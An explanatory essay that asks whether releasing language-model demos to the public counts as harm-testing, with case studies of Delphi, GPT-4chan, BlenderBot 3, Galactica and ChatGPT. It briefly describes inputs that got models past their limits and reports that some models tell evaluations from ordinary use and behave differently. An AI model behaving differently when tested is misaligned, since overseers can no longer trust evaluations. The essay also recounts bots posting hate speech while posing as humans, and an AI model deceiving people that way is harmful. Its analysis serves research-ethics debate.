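# Can a developer justify a public demo of a language model as a test for harm?

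## What does it mean to release a model to the public as a test?

A public demo of a language model is a web page or app where anyone, or any adult who accepts some terms, can type to the model and see its replies. Developers have opened such demos for models that they expected to produce some offensive or untrue text. Some have defended the decision as harm-testing, which means running a model to learn which harmful outputs it produces, how often, and in what circumstances. Critics call the same releases careless, and some doubt that they were tests at all. Much of the disagreement is about details that the word "release" doesn't specify, such as who could reach the model and what the developer had already tried.

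### Why a language model surprises its makers

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is after any stretch of text. To write a reply, it picks one of the likelier words, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The estimates come from training, which adjusts a large set of numbers called the model's weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, reports that the company trained the model, which has 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Developers train later chatbots further to make them helpful and polite, and often add filters. Still, nobody writes the replies beforehand, and the choice among likely words is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a harmless answer one time and an offensive one the next.

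*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers cannot list in advance the bad replies to expect from a model. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add weights, data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right, while a version with 13 billion got 8 percent right and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. A harmful ability could appear in the same way, and tests on a smaller version would then miss it.

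The larger obstacle is that users can type anything. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 different strings of ten words. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any team to try. The fantasy game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-playing, but players found inputs that got the model to discuss any topic. The difficulty persists with newer models. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, described the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

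A company can be quite sure that its chatbot will insult somebody without knowing which questions prompt the insults or whether they occur once in a hundred replies or once in a million. Much of the disagreement over public demos is about how valuable those details are.

### Closed tests

A closed test is any test that does not give the general public access to the model, whether staff or chosen outsiders run it. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful output so that the developer can fix the weakness. Stanford Law School's *The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom* gives the example of a tester who plays a distressed patient, describes symptoms vaguely, and discovers that a medical chatbot responds with cheerful reassurance. If the developer cuts this work short, according to the paper,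 users will encounter such failures instead of testers finding them.

Closed tests can also involve real users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes private betas, which admit a small group of users first, and pilots, in which a few customers try a new use. Developers can also bring in outside specialists. In November 2026, OpenAI began having Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models and safeguards, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls independent evaluation.

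OpenAI found in 2022 that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice because, for instance, they used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those people really write. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use and behave differently in each. These are strong reasons to distrust a good benchmark score, but weaker reasons to distrust closed testing as a whole, since real people use the model for their own purposes in a private beta.

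### Four things that "release" can mean

A developer can publish only sample outputs. In February 2019 OpenAI published hand-picked texts by the full GPT-2 and admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking". Publishing samples exposes almost nobody to harm, but it hardly tests the model, because outsiders cannot try their own prompts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained at the time about the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up".

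A public demo lets outsiders try a model. When the developer runs the demo, the weights stay on its own machines, so it can record conversations, change the model, or take the demo down. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a demo of this kind, which Meta opened in August 2022 for a chatbot with 175 billion weights.

Selling access looks similar from the developer's side. Customers send text to the model and build products on the replies, and the developer can review their plans, limit their usage and end their access. OpenAI began offering access to outside developers and researchers in June 2020. But the people who read the output may be the customers' own customers, who may never have heard of the model's developer.

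Releasing a model's weights differs from opening a demo because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. OpenAI ended the GPT-2 release by publishing the weights of the largest version as what it called a "test case" of a full staged release. It had earlier recorded that an outsider, Adam King, used smaller released models to build TalktoTransformer.com, a public demo that OpenAI did not control. With BlenderBot 3, Meta opened a demo and also offered smaller models for download and the largest to approved researchers. A promise to fix whatever the public finds can cover only the demo, because the fixes don't change copies on other people's computers.

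### From withholding to iterative deployment

The first famous "experiment" in releasing a language model was OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold the full GPT-2. The company feared the model would be used to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the term "responsible disclosure" comes from, it means telling the maker about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing it. In May 2019 OpenAI moved to staged release, in which it released larger versions one at a time and paused to observe after each.

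In March 2022 OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". It had prepared for disinformation campaigns, then caught hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. This is solid evidence that forecasts miss some kinds of misuse, but weaker evidence for public demos, because GPT-3 had begun in a private beta and the company had only recently ended its waiting list. OpenAI also learned from a limited pilot that capping the length of outputs, one of its early precautions, did little to prevent violations.

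Meta went further that August and argued that its demo was part of the research, because researchers could not "predict or simulate every conversational scenario" in the laboratory.

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models and learning about safety from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) ties this approach to the view that AI improves in small steps. If so, the failures of today's model resemble those of the next, and lessons from one apply to the other. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older belief that AI would advance in sudden leaps.

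Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release, rejected this history. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage considered the gradual release of GPT-2 to be iterative deployment already, and feared a rule under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could stop a launch. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that the method works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, which may not describe OpenAI's models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supported iterative deployment for the models of the day, but only if developers use it in part "to figure out when to stop". He thought closed iterative deployment could responsibly go much further than open, because the developer of a closed model has better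 options when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's later statements lean toward closed tests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published in July 2026 after failures during internal use had led the company to pause access, repeats that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. As a remedy, it describes limited, monitored use before wider access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the same order, with contained research first, then closely monitored internal deployment, then external deployment. Because deployment starts with the company's own staff, its first stage is a closed test. The July statement therefore supports learning from real use but weakens the case that the public has to supply that use.

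### The defence as five premises

Developers seldom set the argument out in full. To justify a public demo as harm-testing, it needs five premises:

1. Real use reveals harmful failures. People outside the laboratory bring purposes and phrasings that testers did not think of.
2. No less harmful test would reveal them. That the demo found a failure is not enough; a private beta or a red team must have been likely to miss it.
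3. The exposure is small for what the developer learns. Exposure is the number of harmful outputs that reach people before the developer fixes the failure.
4. The people exposed have agreed. Meta required visitors to be over 18 and to acknowledge that the chatbot could make untrue or offensive statements. A bystander, meaning a person whom the output harms although they did not use the model, has acknowledged nothing.
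5. The developer acts on the findings and shares them. Otherwise the public carries the risk and gets neither a safer model nor the knowledge.

The premises must all be true for the justification to work. Even if a public demo reveals a great deal, involves only willing users, and does little harm, it is still hard to defend if fifty paid testers would have found the same failures in a week.

Treating a public release as a test has a precedent in the ethics of technology. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of any new technology as a social experiment, because some consequences appear only in use. It draws sixteen conditions for such experiments from the ethics of research on human subjects. The first is that there are no other reasonable means of gaining the knowledge. Others require monitoring, containment of risk, deliberate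 scaling up, and willingness to adapt or stop. Van de Poel does not require each person's consent, as medical research does, because the people affected may be impossible to identify and asking each of them would give every individual a veto. The framework instead requires that subjects have information, influence and a way to withdraw, and that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, which is not something a visitor can do by ticking a box on a web page.

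### The opposing view

Critics answer that the developer already knows the model is harmful. Meta's terms of use support this, since a company cannot warn visitors about offensive statements it does not expect. OpenAI conceded in 2022 that it had first viewed GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and had filtered toxic training data less aggressively than it might have. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, told Nolan that OpenAI's philosophy was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without first testing it properly in isolation. A defender can reply that a developer may know a model will sometimes offend without knowing when or how often. That is fair, but it justifies a demo only if the developer needs those details to fix the model and could not get them more easily.

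The developer also gains from the release. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at a developer, listed economic, scientific and prestige motives for deploying large models, and Mowshowitz listed a massive increase in capital and attention for OpenAI among the main effects of ChatGPT. Publicity alone proves little about motive, since critics in 2019 accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt for *withholding* GPT-2. Sponsors of drug trials also hope to profit. The problem is that the company with the most to gain from opening the demo is usually the one that decides whether closed testing is complete and whether the exposure is small.

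Meanwhile, other people bear the harm. When Microsoft gave more than a million people access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine, Mims (2023) wrote of a massive experiment in which "we are the test subjects". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said companies rushing out such products were "experimenting in the wild" instead of reducing risks beforehand. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen, writing in Tech Policy Press, called the spread of human-like chatbots a "massive unauthorized social experiment on the public". The harms that concern critics go well beyond rudeness. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) recounts lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with vulnerable users, including one from the family of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide.

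Drug companies experiment on people with prior approval, under a written protocol, and with consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that no other industry would be allowed such "reckless experimenting on the public". Taken literally, this goes too far. The stronger complaint is that AI developers use the word "experiment" without accepting the obligations that drug companies meet.

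### What separates a test from a launch

Some of those obligations concern whether a release is a test at all, a question that comes before whether it is justified. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, holds that an experiment always has the explicit aim of learning. A developer should therefore be able to state, before opening the demo, a question that could have an unfavorable answer. Asking how often ordinary users receive abusive replies would meet this requirement, while asking what people will make of the demo is closer to market research.

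The developer also needs a way to measure harm. *Editors' Overview* summarises the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between experiments in the scientific sense and non-experimental observation. A company that releases a demo and waits for complaints is observing. It may learn something, but it can't calculate a rate unless it also counts the replies that drew no complaint, and it will undercount problems that users don't notice. Meta did better with BlenderBot 3. Visitors could mark any message with a thumbs-down and give a reason, and within days Meta reported feedback from 25 percent of participants on 260,000 messages, with 0.11 percent (roughly 290) flagged as inappropriate. But Meta had also required visitors to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, so its figure is an estimate for well-behaved users and is of little use for predicting what happens with hostile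 ones.

A test needs a stopping rule set in advance. Developers accept this principle for more serious dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause. The same reasoning applies to a rude chatbot, because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the results can always pick one just above them. In its announcement of BlenderBot 3, Meta did not specify a rate of flagged messages at which it would close the demo.

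The last mark of a test is that its results are published, even if they are unwelcome. The Helsinki Declaration, the main international code for medical research, requires researchers to register their studies publicly and publish the outcomes. Van de Poel noted both duties but included neither in the sixteen conditions. Publication is harder to leave out when a developer claims that a demo serves the public by finding failures, because other developers can avoid a failure only if they hear of it. In a joint set of principles in 2022, OpenAI and other model providers endorsed publicly disclosing lessons about safety and misuse. Meta made a broader promise to share the demo's conversations as well as its own conclusions, which would let outsiders check the 0.11 percent figure.

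## How were the first public demos defended and attacked?

In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and had to pull it within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist tweets, as Colin Allen and Brett Karlan recall in an essay for the Carnegie Council. Tay learned from its users in real time, so people who sent it abuse shaped its next replies.

The demos of 2021 and 2022 got into similar trouble, usually within days, but their developers were more willing to describe them as research. Whether that description fits depends on whether the developers asked a question that could have an unfavourable answer, had a way to measure harm, set a stopping rule in advance, and published the results.

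### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, opened a demo called Ask Delphi on 14 October 2021. A visitor typed in a situation, such as mowing the lawn at 3 a.m., and received a short moral verdict such as "it's bad" or "it's acceptable". *Delphi* (2021), the paper that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released with the demo, is about what it would take to teach a machine to behave ethically. They took a language model and trained it further on 1.7 million examples of moral judgment, a figure given in GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*. Some of the situations came from Reddit forums. The judgments came from online workers, who were told to answer according to what they thought were the moral norms of the United States, as The Verge reported in *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021).

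At first the demo had almost no safeguards. Within days the institute (AI2) added a disclaimer, and soon afterwards terms with three boxes to tick. Each verdict came with a link for sharing it on Twitter. AI2 (2021) reported millions of inputs in the first few weeks.

Many of the verdicts were silly and some were bigoted. Delphi approved a white supremacist slogan, and The Verge found that adding "if it makes everyone happy" to a description could win approval for anything, including genocide. Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reported that when a user asked about a man walking towards you at night, Delphi replied "It's okay" if the man was white and gave a racist reply if he was black. A feature that ranked two statements by how acceptable they were did particularly badly, placing being straight above being gay, and the institute withdrew it. The 2022 revision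 of the *Delphi* paper says this was not the feature's intended use, which is a weak excuse because the institute had invited the public to explore the system's limitations.

That invitation was the core of the defence. According to the demo's terms, its purpose was to investigate the promises and, "more importantly, the limitations" of modelling people's moral judgments. Jiang told Futurism that Delphi was a research prototype, "not built to give people advice", and that the team wanted to highlight how far machines lag behind humans in moral reasoning. In a blog post, the researchers admitted to mistakes and to being surprised at how hard people online would try to expose Delphi's flaws.

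Allen and Karlan thought the surprise was inexcusable, since anyone half familiar with Tay should have expected a repeat. They also worried that visitors who were not hostile might never come across the flaws, and might credit a machine named after an oracle with moral authority. Karlan told Futurism that disclaimers would not prevent this. The screenshots circulating on Twitter did not help judge how serious the problem was, because people were posting the outrageous verdicts they had gone looking for, and hardly anyone posts a verdict that seemed sensible and that they then followed.

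Delphi's bigoted verdicts insulted people who may never have visited the site. The AI Incident Database's *Research Prototype AI, Delphi, Reportedly Gave Racially Biased Answers on Ethics* lists minority groups as the party allegedly harmed, and most of their members had not used the demo.

### "Unsafe at any accuracy"

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), the most thorough attack on Delphi, appeared within weeks of the launch and challenged the premise of the project. It said little about Delphi's notorious verdicts and did not reprint them, to avoid spreading them further. The developers had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right. The paper argued that a program that issues verdicts on new cases tells people what they ought to do, whatever its makers intend.

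*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), published the following summer, sharpened the argument. Training on many people's judgments is a kind of averaging. Averaging works when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, because the ox has a true weight and the errors tend to cancel out, but moral opinion has no such independent check. Hostility to Roma people is common in much of Europe, and in some places most people share it, so a model trained on crowd judgments could learn it as if it were correct. People can challenge a neighbour who holds that view, but Delphi's users have nobody to argue with, because the workers never saw the case and the institute says the output isn't advice. Talat and colleagues concluded that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy".

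If the critics are right, the demo could not have tested the most important question, which is whether anyone should build a machine that gives verdicts. Complaints from visitors only help a developer correct particular verdicts. The critique also did not depend on the demo. Many of its examples came from the developers' own paper, including the verdict that it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is barely a moral question.

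Even if all this is true, letting the public try Delphi could still have been useful. The Verge thought it showed in "wonderfully clear terms" why nobody should trust software with moral questions, and Jiang's remark about the gap between machines and humans makes a similar point. But in that case the developers were teaching the public something they themselves already believed. That may be worthwhile, but it needs a different justification from a test.

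Delphi nevertheless looks more like a test than its reputation suggests. Its stated aim was too vague for any result to count against it, and the institute announced no point at which it would close the demo. But the developers did measure its performance. According to GeekWire, Delphi agreed with human ethical norms 92.1 percent of the time in the laboratory and a little over 80 percent "in the wild". The developers also reported in their revised paper that the demo had received more than four million queries, and that they had relabelled 78,131 of them to train an improved version. That version's error rate on a set of questions about human rights was 0.68 percent, down from 1.30. The main weakness is that a rate of agreement is a poor measure of harm, because a mistaken verdict on lawn-mowing lowers it as much as a racist one.

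### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about what he called "the most horrible model on the internet". He had taken GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on more than three million threads from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and misogynist posts are common. The resulting model, GPT-4chan, imitated those threads well. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who had criticised Kilcher at the time, wrote an account of the affair for The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI.

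Kilcher then set up bots that used the model to post on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours, and many users were confused until the number of posts revealed the bots. He also opened a website where anyone could try the model, and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The website was a public demo in the ordinary sense, but the bots were not, because people on /pol/ had not chosen to try a language model.

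In the documentation he published with the weights, Kilcher warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech. He strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits on scope, impact and duration, which seems inconsistent with how he used his own bots. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and some were sharing copies elsewhere. Kilcher had, however, contacted Hugging Face before the release, and an employee there said the feature for restricting access had not been ready. Kurenkov replied that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for the weights, as he did for the logs of the bots' activity.

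Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the experiment would never pass a research ethics board. Kilcher answered that two requests for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm had gone unanswered, and that he would have accepted a plausible harm that existing models could not cause. His point about existing models is a separate argument about access, but his demand for an instance drew some good replies. Anna Rogers pointed out that effects on mental health are cumulative, like those of passive smoking. Jonathan Mannhart compared Kilcher to a polluter who asks to see the case of lung cancer that his own fumes caused. Kurenkov said it was like releasing a malware kit and announcing a few days later that nobody had shown any damage.

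The replies are right that when a harm is spread thinly over many people, it may be impossible to trace any one person's share to its source, even if the total is large. But they don't show that the total was large here. Kilcher told a reporter that bots and vile language were entirely expected on /pol/, and it's plausible that 30,000 more posts changed little there. Kurenkov claimed only that Kilcher's actions were "harmful and unethical to some extent".

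As a defence of a test, however, the demand for a documented victim wrongly puts the burden of proof on critics. Anyone who says an experiment did no harm should have looked for harm. Kilcher had logs of the bots' exchanges with 4chan users and offered them to researchers, so a study was possible, but he does not seem to have carried one out. Because nobody was measuring harm, critics would have struggled to document a victim even if there were some.

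It is also unclear what the project would have tested. Kilcher called it a "prank". He also promoted the model as more truthful than GPT-3 because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so a model could improve its score just by answering more randomly. On Kilcher's public chat server, Kurenkov found traces of an earlier plan to write a paper on the bots as a sort of Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a machine from a human. That test would at least have had an uncertain outcome, but it would not have measured harm, and Kilcher dropped the paper. Kurenkov found no written discussion of possible harms on the server.

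Supporters made a better case for the model than for the bots. One wrote that it must be acceptable to train such models "for illustrative and academic purposes", and researchers do train models on hate speech to build tools that detect it. Kurenkov agreed that GPT-4chan could save such researchers time. But he added that none of the four comparable projects he knew of had released a model trained to generate hate speech, and that one, ToxiGen, had openly weighed the benefits against the risks.

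On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan, and by 5 July it had 360 signatories. They accepted that there could be a reasonable case for training a language model on toxic speech, for instance to detect toxicity online. They objected to Kilcher using the model to post hateful comments deceptively, through bots that did not identify themselves, for what he described as a prank and light-hearted trolling. The signatories included people on opposite sides of the argument over Delphi, among them Zeerak Talat, a critic of it, and Oren Etzioni, one of its authors and then chief executive of the Allen Institute.

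### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened its BlenderBot 3 demo on 5 August 2022, two months after Kilcher's video. Visitors had to be adults in the United States and promise not to provoke the bot. Meta AI also described a technical safeguard called Director, in which a classifier trained on human feedback works alongside the language model, and the chatbot produces a sentence only when the two agree. Because Meta planned to train later versions on the public's conversations, it developed ways to filter out or discount feedback from users who seemed malicious, a sensible precaution after Tay.

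The chatbot caused offence almost immediately. Meyer (2022) reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that it had repeated anti-Semitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. In various conversations it also claimed to be a Christian and a plumber.

Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's fundamental AI research, responded on 8 August that some of the replies were "painful" to see, but she maintained that public demos were important for building robust chatbots and closing the remaining gap before they could become products. The demo had already collected 70,000 conversations, which Meta would use to improve the model. Unlike the Delphi researchers, Pineau did not claim to be surprised. Meta had warned at the launch that the chatbot could be rude or offensive, and had presented the demo as a way to make future chatbots better.

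Meyer thought this "actually fair enough", since few people would want a company to release an offensive chatbot as a finished product. He noted how much attitudes had changed since Tay. But he criticized the demo as too narrow, because a company that learns only from Americans may build American assumptions into products for everyone. Meyer was writing from Berlin and could not try the chatbot. He acknowledged that the restriction probably spared Meta legal trouble in countries such as Germany, where courts treat Holocaust denial harshly. Restricting access to a demo can therefore reduce harm, but it can also limit what the developer learns.

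Pineau's main figure was the 0.11 percent of messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. At that rate, someone who reads a hundred messages has about a one in ten chance of seeing an inappropriate one. Meta had already reported a rate of 0.16 percent from the live demo in its launch announcement, which suggests that it had a fair estimate before most of the public tried the demo. The later figure is lower, but the difference may not be an improvement, because the users may have been different too.

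Meta described the demo as its "most stringent safety test". That is a reasonable description for ordinary conversation, but visitors promised not to provoke the bot, which left hostile use largely untested. If some visitors broke the promise, the flagged messages came from an unknown mix of friendly and hostile users. The promise is defensible as a way to reduce harm, but it meant that Meta still needed red-teaming to learn about deliberate abuse.

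Even so, BlenderBot 3 was closer to a real test than any other release of the period. Meta wanted to know how often the chatbot gave inappropriate replies in natural conversations, published a rate within days, and later studied the conversations in more detail. But without a stopping rule, Pineau could present a rate of 0.11 percent as reassuring, and nobody could say what rate would have been alarming.

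### How could Pineau condemn one release and defend the other?

Pineau had signed the statement against GPT-4chan, and a few weeks later she defended a chatbot that repeated anti-Semitic tropes. The two cases differ in real ways, some more important than others, though a cynic might conclude that a large company can call its release research while an individual gets censured for a prank.

The most obvious difference is purpose. Meta had worked to prevent BlenderBot 3 from giving offensive replies. Kilcher trained GPT-4chan to imitate a forum full of hate speech, although he objected when Oakden-Rayner described it as explicitly designed to produce harmful content. Meta also kept more control. It could change or close the demo, and it gave the largest model only to researchers whose requests it approved, while anyone could download GPT-4chan. Unlike the people on /pol/, visitors to Meta's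 demo knew they were talking to a machine and had chosen to do so.

Suppose Meta had let BlenderBot 3 post on a public forum under human-looking names, with the same good intentions and the same filters. The statement's complaint about deception would apply in full, so Meta's better intentions would not have been enough without the disclosure and the choice. Now suppose Kilcher had opened only a website, with a clear warning and an age check. Many people would still have found it distasteful, and there would still be good reasons not to release the weights, but the complaint about deception would disappear. The disclosure and the choice can therefore justify most of the difference in Pineau's positions by themselves.

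Screenshots spread BlenderBot's anti-Semitic remarks to people who had never visited the demo, which weakens the distinction somewhat, though those readers at least knew that a machine had written the remarks. More importantly, these differences clear Meta only of the particular charge against Kilcher. They do not show that Meta needed the public to find the failures, or that the exposure was worth it.

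### Galactica

Meta's next public demo, Galactica, opened in mid-November 2022 and lasted three days. Galactica was a set of six language models for science, the largest with 120 billion weights, trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Meta advertised that it could summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems and generate wiki articles. This time anyone could use the demo. The main safeguard was four disclaimers about hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model has made up.

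Some of Galactica's output was offensive, but critics objected mostly to its falsehoods. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) collected their complaints. Gary Marcus reported that a Wikipedia-style text about him was plausibly phrased but 85 percent incorrect. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, found that Galactica cited papers that do not exist. He predicted that such text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect, and he thought a warning about hallucinations was not enough. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected that language models have no access to truth, only to information about how words are distributed in their training data.

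A thumbs-down button like BlenderBot's would have missed many of Galactica's errors, because users tend not to notice invented references. Visitors to BlenderBot could recognise an anti-Semitic remark without any expertise, but Galactica's users would have had to look up a paper to discover that it did not exist. Marcus could judge the text about himself because he already knew the facts.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a demo, not a finished product or a substitute for thinking, and compared it to a driving assistant. The comparison is limited because a driver who is watching the road can see the car drifting out of its lane, but a scientist can't see that a date or a reference is wrong without doing some of the work that the tool was supposed to save. After Meta took the demo down, LeCun complained that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing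 it". Yet Marcus's example was a wiki article, which is one of the things Meta had advertised.

The Decoder itself offered a better defence. Researchers were likely to use ordinary language models in their work anyway, and those might be less accurate than Galactica. Also, the flood of fake news that commentators predicted when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 did not seem to have arrived by late 2022. This is a good argument against abandoning the research, but a weaker one for the public demo, because Meta could continue the research without it, and did. The models remained available to researchers after the demo closed.

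A year after the launch, Meta's Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" with a low-key release, and that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big. She regretted that it came without a guide to responsible use, and said that today Meta would "manage the release". But Meta had helped create the public's expectations. Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica’s dis-assemblage*, found a mismatch between Meta's promotional claims and the model's "abysmal outputs".

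Ross Taylor, who had worked on Galactica, gave a franker account, which Willison (2023) reproduced. Taylor said that the team had eight people, far fewer than others building such models, and was overstretched when it released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has learned to predict text but has not had the later training that makes a chatbot more helpful and better behaved. Taylor said that the team had foreseen the likely criticisms but lost sight of the obvious under the workload. It wanted a demo partly to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model, which would help with that later training. Journalists instead asked about things outside Galactica's field, and Taylor conceded that the team "should have known better".

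The team wanted to learn what scientists would ask the model. That is a genuine research question, and a more specific one than the question of Delphi's promises and limitations, but it is not about harm, so this part of the plan does not count as harm-testing. A public demo was also a poor way to answer it, because an open web page mixed scientists' questions with those of journalists and curious visitors. A closed test with a few hundred invited scientists would have given a cleaner sample and exposed far fewer people to invented references. The team also didn't need a model without checks, because scientists would presumably have asked a more carefully prepared model much the same things.

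Meta had not announced a stopping rule for Galactica either, and in practice the outcry served as one. The outcry also affected the next release. When Meta introduced Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. LeCun explained that people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta the last time it made a language model available to everyone. His reason for restricting access was how critics had behaved, rather than anything Meta had learned from the Galactica demo.

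### ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, about two weeks after Galactica's launch, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a research preview. Like Galactica, ChatGPT tended to invent facts. OpenAI acknowledged this in its announcement and said it was "challenging" to fix. As VentureBeat recounted, the problem did not slow ChatGPT's rise, and an estimated 100 million people a month were using it within two months.

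The more likely explanation for the difference is that Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where a made-up reference is close to fraud, while people came to ChatGPT with no fixed idea of what it was for. ChatGPT had also received the further training that Galactica lacked, which made it more useful and less likely to produce output that embarrassed OpenAI. Candour does not explain the difference, since Galactica also carried disclaimers about hallucinations. Accuracy may not explain it either, since Pineau maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training data, although she gave VentureBeat no figures.

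ChatGPT did not necessarily do less harm than Galactica. Exposure to a model's errors depends on how many people use it as well as how often it goes wrong, and Galactica's demo, which closed after three days, reached far fewer people than ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users. Even if ChatGPT's replies were much more accurate than Galactica's, many more false statements would have reached people who could not check them. The outcry over Galactica and the enthusiasm for ChatGPT are therefore poor guides to the harm each caused.

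OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview", which suggested that the company was still trying to learn something from it. OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT invented facts, but not how often this would happen in real use or with what consequences. The launch announcement set no rate of false answers at which the company would end the preview, and a year later ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users.

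## What does a public demo find that other tests would miss?

The first two premises of the defence are that real use reveals harmful failures and that less harmful tests would miss them. Developers have good evidence for the first premise, but the second is harder to establish because they rarely run a public demo and a closed test on the same model and compare the results. However, some developers have published enough about one kind of test to show what another kind missed.

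### What BlenderBot's visitors taught Meta

In 2023 Meta introduced BlenderBot 3x, a version of BlenderBot 3 trained on conversations from the public demo. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the full dataset contains more than 353,000 conversations, with 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback, all from visitors who had agreed to share them. Meta published the data, as it had promised at the launch. The paper's analysis covers the first three and a half months, or about 228,000 conversations.

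Xu and colleagues paid three workers to judge each message in a sample and took the majority vote. The workers judged 1.1 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, but visitors had flagged only about 0.1 percent. Pineau's reassuring figure of 0.11 percent was therefore probably too low by a factor of ten. At the higher rate, someone who reads a hundred messages has about a two in three chance of seeing an inappropriate one, instead of one in ten. Of the messages that visitors did flag as inappropriate, the workers rated 46 percent as good, so the flags were also unreliable.

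The demo also showed how hostile the public could be. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter marked more than 5 percent of its messages as unsafe, a cutoff they admit is fairly arbitrary. By that measure, about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial, although every visitor had promised not to provoke the chatbot. The workers judged 2.4 percent of the chatbot's messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6 percent in the others. But visitors flagged about 0.1 percent in both groups, so a developer who relied on the thumbs-down button would have concluded that hostile users had no effect on the chatbot's behavior.

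In Meta's small trial before the launch, the people who came to the chatbot through a few advertisements were much less hostile and seldom raised divisive political issues. After the press and social media took up the story, many visitors wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive. A defender of public demos can fairly say that the trial would have misled Meta. But publicity about the demo caused some of the visitors' hostility, so the same proportion may not hold for the next chatbot. Meta also didn't need a public demo to learn that some people abuse chatbots, because Tay had shown this six years earlier.

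### Did the demo make the chatbot safer?

Xu and colleagues filtered out malicious feedback by training a model on part of the ratings, having it predict the rest, and dropping the ratings of any visitor who disagreed with the predictions too often. When they trained the full-size chatbot, they also dropped supposedly good examples from users who had written unsafe messages. The training then made replies like the good examples more likely and those like the bad ones less likely.

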